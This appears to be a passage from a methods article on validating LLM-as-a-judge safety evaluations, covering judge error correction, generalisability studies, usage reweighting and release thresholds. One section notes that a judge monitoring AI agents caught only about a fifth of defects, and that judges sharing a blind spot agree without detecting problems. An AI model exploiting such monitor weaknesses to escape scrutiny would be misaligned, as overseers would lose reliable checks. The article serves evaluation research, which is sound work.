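Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores on the rubric's criteria. Four judges compared models' answers with a baseline's on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. They scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues used regression to predict the verdict from the five scores:

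overall = β₀ + β₁(correctness) + β₂(completeness) + … + β₅(style) + error

They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores. This is how much of the variation in verdicts the better version failed to explain:

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 52–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 71–91% |

Some unexplained variance is legitimate. Judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion mattered for the kind of question, so a judge might reasonably give weight to conciseness for one question and ignore it for another. One set of weights for all questions can't capture that. But sensible changes of weight seem unlikely to account for 91%.

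The judges also barely separated the criteria, with correlations above 0.93 between most pairs. Feuer and colleagues conclude that supposedly distinct criteria were interchangeable. This is plausible, but their data contain only one method, LLM judging. Better models may really be more correct, more complete and better written, and human scores on the same criteria would be needed to distinguish the two explanations. Campbell and Fiske complained in 1959 that researchers often published only this kind of fragment of a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

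The study covers one benchmark and four judges that are now old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current models. The developer can easily run the check on its own judge by having it score each kind of harm in the rubric before giving the overall label, then running the regression. If the scores don't predict the label, the developer needs to find out what does predict it.

### Correcting a flag rate for the judge's errors

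If the developer knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the flag rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it doesn't flag. Solving the earlier equation for the flag rate gives h, the true share of harmful answers:

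h = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The developer's judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. For the new model, the formula gives (0.117 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85, or 2%. For its predecessor, it gives 0.034 / 0.85, or 4%. The flag rate fell by only about an eighth, but the correction shows that the true rate halved.

The formula corrects the flag rate properly only with the right error rates. If the judge's false alarm rate on the new model has risen to 12%, the flag rate is 13.66%. With the old specificity of 0.90, the formula then returns 4.3%, which makes the safer model look slightly worse than its predecessor.

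Even without such a change, the corrected rates are imprecise. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + h² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the flag rate on n test answers, q₁ is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ harmful answers, and q₀ is the specificity estimated from m₀ harmless ones. For the new model, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 7%. About 98% of the variance comes from having only 200 harmless answers in the validation set, so running more test prompts would hardly narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, then using the remaining budget to label more of whichever kind of answer contributes more uncertainty.

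The difference between the two models looks much more precise. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the false alarm rate cancels out and the difference is (13.4% − 11.7%) / 0.85, or 2.0 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.1. This precision depends on equal error rates, the assumption most in doubt.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a real case in which that assumption failed. The study compared two models on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a language-model exam with known answers. Fiedler measured the judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In biology, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence. The correction divides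 by J, so a small J also magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model.

Researchers often can't fully check this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses 164 labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs taken from reviews of scientific papers, and acknowledges that this assumes constant error rates. A developer in that position could report a range. If the false alarm rate on the new model is between 9% and 11%, the share of harmful answers is between 0.8% and 3.1%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops an estimator for judges whose error rates are known only within limits.

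### Fresh labels from the new model

Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowed error rates. People label a random sample of the new model's own answers, the judge labels all of them, and the estimate combines the two:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate overall − flag rate in the sample)

Suppose people find 25 harmful answers in a sample of 1,000, or 2.5%. The judge flags 13.7% of the sample but only 11.7% of all 10,000 answers, which suggests that harmful answers are slightly overrepresented in the sample. The formula therefore lowers the human figure by the 2-point difference multiplied by λ, a factor chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Here λ is about 0.15, so the estimate is 2.5% − 0.3%, or 2.2%.

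In this case, most of the judge's flags are false alarms, so even an unlimited number of its verdicts would reduce the variance of the human estimate by only about 14%. If its false alarm rate were 1%, the verdicts could reduce that variance by about 62%.

The developer can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by sampling flagged and unflagged answers separately. It could label 500 of each from each model, then average the harmful shares, weighted by each group's share of all answers. The estimated difference between the models would be about 2.0 percentage points, plus or minus 0.8, compared with plus or minus 1.5 from simple random samples of 1,000 answers per model. Neither design assumes that the judge treats the models alike, and labeling the unflagged sample can also reveal harmful answers that the judge missed.

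Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the labelled answers come from a different source than the answers being scored, so it suits a developer that can label the new model's answers. A developer that can't do this can use the Rogan–Gladen correction, which still works when the mix of harmful and harmless answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Chen and colleagues point out that such corrections depend on a sound calibration set. If the raters overlook dangerous doses, the corrected rate will leave them out too.

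### Other prompts, judges and wordings

For the generalisation inference, the developer needs to know whether its result depends on the particular prompts, judge and rubric wording it happened to use. A generalisability study varies all of them. Several judges score every model's answers to the same prompts under several wordings of the rubric, and an analysis of variance splits the variation in scores into components:

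- **Model:** real differences between the models' average scores
- **Model × prompt:** some models do relatively better on some prompts
- **Model × judge:** some judges favour some models
- **Model × wording:** some wordings favour some models
- **Remainder:** everything else, including changes when the same judge repeats a verdict

A judge that is equally harsh on every model doesn't affect the comparison, so harshness has no place in the list. Leaving out smaller interactions, the error in comparing models is:

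error variance = (model × prompt)/nₚ + (model × judge)/nⱼ + (model × wording)/n_w + remainder/(nₚ · nⱼ · n_w)

Each n is the number of prompts, judges or wordings. The generalisability coefficient is the model component divided by the sum of the model component and the error variance. Suppose the five components are 0.10, 1.20, 0.03, 0.01 and 2.00:

| Design | Judge calls per model | Error variance | Coefficient |
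|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, one judge, one wording | 100 | 0.072 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 prompts, one judge, one wording | 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.71 |
| 100 prompts, three judges, two wordings | 600 | 0.030 | 0.77 |

The third design is better than the second and uses about a sixteenth of the calls. More prompts can't reduce the error that comes from relying on one judge and one wording.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this limit using 350,000 judgments. On MT-Bench questions with a general 0-to-5 rubric, one judge could reach a coefficient of at most 0.60 when the study counted all nine judges, including a deliberately weak one. With only the six current judges, the limit was just under the usual target of 0.8. With all 80 MT-Bench questions, one judge could tell two systems apart only if they differed by at least 0.54 points. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench,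 and none reached 0.54 points on the same scale. Their median was 0.17. The threshold comes from Anand's judges and rubric, so some of those improvements may still be real.

Changing the rubric helped more than adding judges. Using MT-Bench's own prompt, scale and reference answers raised the limit from 0.62 to 0.80 on the same questions and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Asking judges to compare two answers directly raised it to 0.99, though that result covers only 11 systems. Direct comparison also gave the answer shown first an advantage of 8.6 percentage points, so evaluators have to run each comparison in both orders.

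Anand compared two rubrics but did not test many wordings of the same one. Zhu points out that repeating a prompt reveals only random variation in the judge's output, so researchers must paraphrase the instruction to learn how much its wording matters, and that three paraphrases give only an imprecise answer. Caching can also make judges look perfectly consistent across repeats if researchers don't notice it. In Anand's study, the service at first returned an identical cached response to 99.8% of repeated requests.

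With only two models, the developer can't estimate these components well, but it can check whether the new model keeps its lead. Three judges and three wordings on 1,000 prompts would take 18,000 verdicts across both models, fewer than the 20,000 it already has. If the lead disappears under some reasonable combinations of judge and wording, the developer shouldn't claim that the new model is safer. The judges should come from different companies, since Anand found about 2.2 times as much disagreement between model families as within them. But if all the judges share a blind spot, they will still agree closely, and the study won't detect the problem.

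### Outcomes outside the test

The extrapolation inference needs evidence from outside the test. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) describe an early series of TREC web search evaluations in which several teams concluded that hyperlink information didn't help and probably made results worse. Hyperlinks are extremely useful for web search, but the evaluations' tasks and standard of relevance didn't reflect how people used the web. More accurate labels for the same tasks wouldn't have corrected the conclusion.

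Thomas and colleagues argue that the best assessor is someone with relevant expertise who needed the information. They add that disagreement between an LLM judge and hired assessors doesn't show which of them is wrong. For the developer, such an assessor might be a nurse who used the chatbot's answer at work and later found out whether it was right. Epoch AI's trial of models on its own research tasks came close to this, because the graders would otherwise have had to use the work or redo it.

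An easier step is to reweight the test by how often people make each kind of request. Suppose half the test prompts ask about weapons and half ask for health advice. The new model gives harmful answers to 1% of the weapons prompts and 3% of the health prompts, while its predecessor gives them to 7% and 1%. On the test as a whole, the new model averages 2% and its predecessor 4%. If real users ask 50 health questions for every question about weapons, the rates in use would be about 3.0% for the new model and 1.1% for its predecessor, which reverses the ranking.

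Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. They propose multiplying the share of each type of request that a model fails to refuse by how common that type is in real conversations. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of real use, and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93%. By their formula, unrefused requests for sexual content would be about 800 times as common as unrefused requests about self-harm. (Their table gives a lower figure for sexual content, but its inputs multiply to 0.9%.) The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, which is doubtful.

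The strongest evidence would come from a limited release in which the developer randomly assigns users to the new model or its predecessor and counts confirmed incidents. If serious incidents occur in one in 10,000 conversations with the old model and at half that rate with the new one, the developer needs about 470,000 conversations with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Incident reports can also be biased, because users may be less likely to report bad advice from a model that sounds calm and careful.

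The same judge would miss the same kinds of defect if the developer used it to monitor the release. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions. It caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect (a recall of about 0.2) and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. The paper rightly concludes that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge is almost no evidence of how common defects are. The developer would also need people to read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

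Studies that report "predictive validity" don't always test outcomes of this kind. Contreras used the term for comparing models' self-descriptions with ratings of their responses, which doesn't measure what later happened to users.

### The release decision

For the decision inference, the developer has to say how bad each possible mistake would be. It might release a model that is worse than its predecessor, or hold back one that is better. Releasing has the lower expected cost when:

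probability that the new model is worse < cost of wrongly holding back / (cost of wrongly holding back + cost of wrongly releasing)

If a wrong release would be 19 times as bad as a wrong delay, the developer should release only if the chance that the new model is worse is below 5%. People will disagree about the ratio, but writing it down lets them argue about it before anyone knows the result.

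The harm rate also needs to be weighted by severity. Suppose 10 of the new model's 200 harmful answers could kill someone, compared with 2 of its predecessor's 400. If a potentially fatal answer counts as 100 minor ones, the new model's weighted total is 1,190 and its predecessor's is 598, so the new model does about twice the weighted harm with half as many harmful answers. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels they use.

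The developer should set its threshold before it sees the scores. With three judges, three wordings and ten categories of harm, it could make 90 comparisons, and some would probably favour the new model by chance. If nobody can name a result that would stop the release, the evaluation isn't informing the decision. A reasonable rule might require the upper end of the 95% interval for the rate of harmful answers to be below 3%, with no increase in potentially fatal ones.

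### A validation plan for one page

This plan orders the steps by how much each reveals relative to the effort it takes. If three people rate each answer and spend two minutes each, the original 400 labels took 40 hours.

| Step | Inference | Result that would count against the claim | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim, the costs of error and the release threshold | Decision | Nobody can name a result that would stop the release | One meeting |
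| 2. Label 100 flagged answers from each model | Scoring | Correct flags are as common for the new model as for the old one | 20 hours |
| 3. Reweight the results by how often users make each kind of request | Extrapolation | The new model loses its lead | A few hours |
| 4. Edit harmful content and surface style separately in 100 answers | Scoring | Verdicts follow the style or ignore the harm | About 20 hours |
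| 5. Rescore 1,000 prompts per model with three judges and three wordings | Generalisation | The lead depends on the judge or the wording | 18,000 judge calls |
| 6. Have clinicians score 300 answers for harm and rudeness | Scoring | The judge's harm scores follow rudeness more than the clinicians' harm scores | About 35 hours |
| 7. Extend the labels to 500 flagged and 500 unflagged answers per model | Scoring and decision | The interval for the difference includes zero, or the harm rate could exceed 3% | 180 more hours |
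| 8. Randomly assign some users to each model | Extrapolation | Confirmed incidents are no rarer with the new model | About 940,000 conversations |

Step 2 is especially useful for the time it takes because it separates the two explanations for the lower flag rate. If the new model is safer, about 16 of its 100 flagged answers should be harmful. If it is no safer and only writes in a calmer style that triggers fewer false alarms, about 32 should be, compared with about 28 for the predecessor. Multiplying these shares by the flag rates gives the percentage of all answers that are both flagged and harmful, which is 1.9% for a safer new model, 3.8% for one that is only calmer, and 3.8% for the predecessor. A sample of 100 is small, but it will usually distinguish 16 from 32, and it takes half as long as the validation the developer has already done. It can't reveal harmful answers that the judge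 missed, so step 7 includes unflagged ones.

The first five steps take about 45 hours of people's time, little more than the original labels took. This answers most of the common objection that developers replace models and judges too quickly to do all the steps. Developers can also reuse much of the work. They can test the next judge with the edited answers from step 4, and use the threshold and the data on users' requests for the next model. Norman and colleagues offer a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" based on their findings about agreement, repeatability and bias. A short protocol like this is a sensible minimum for checking a judge, but a developer that wants to make claims about users also needs step 3, and preferably step 8.

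The later steps are expensive, and a small company may never have 940,000 conversations to study. If it stops after step 7 with good results, it can say that its new model gave about half as many harmful answers as its predecessor on these test prompts, by the standards of its human raters. It can't say that the new model will reduce harm to users, and it should tell customers that it hasn't tested this.
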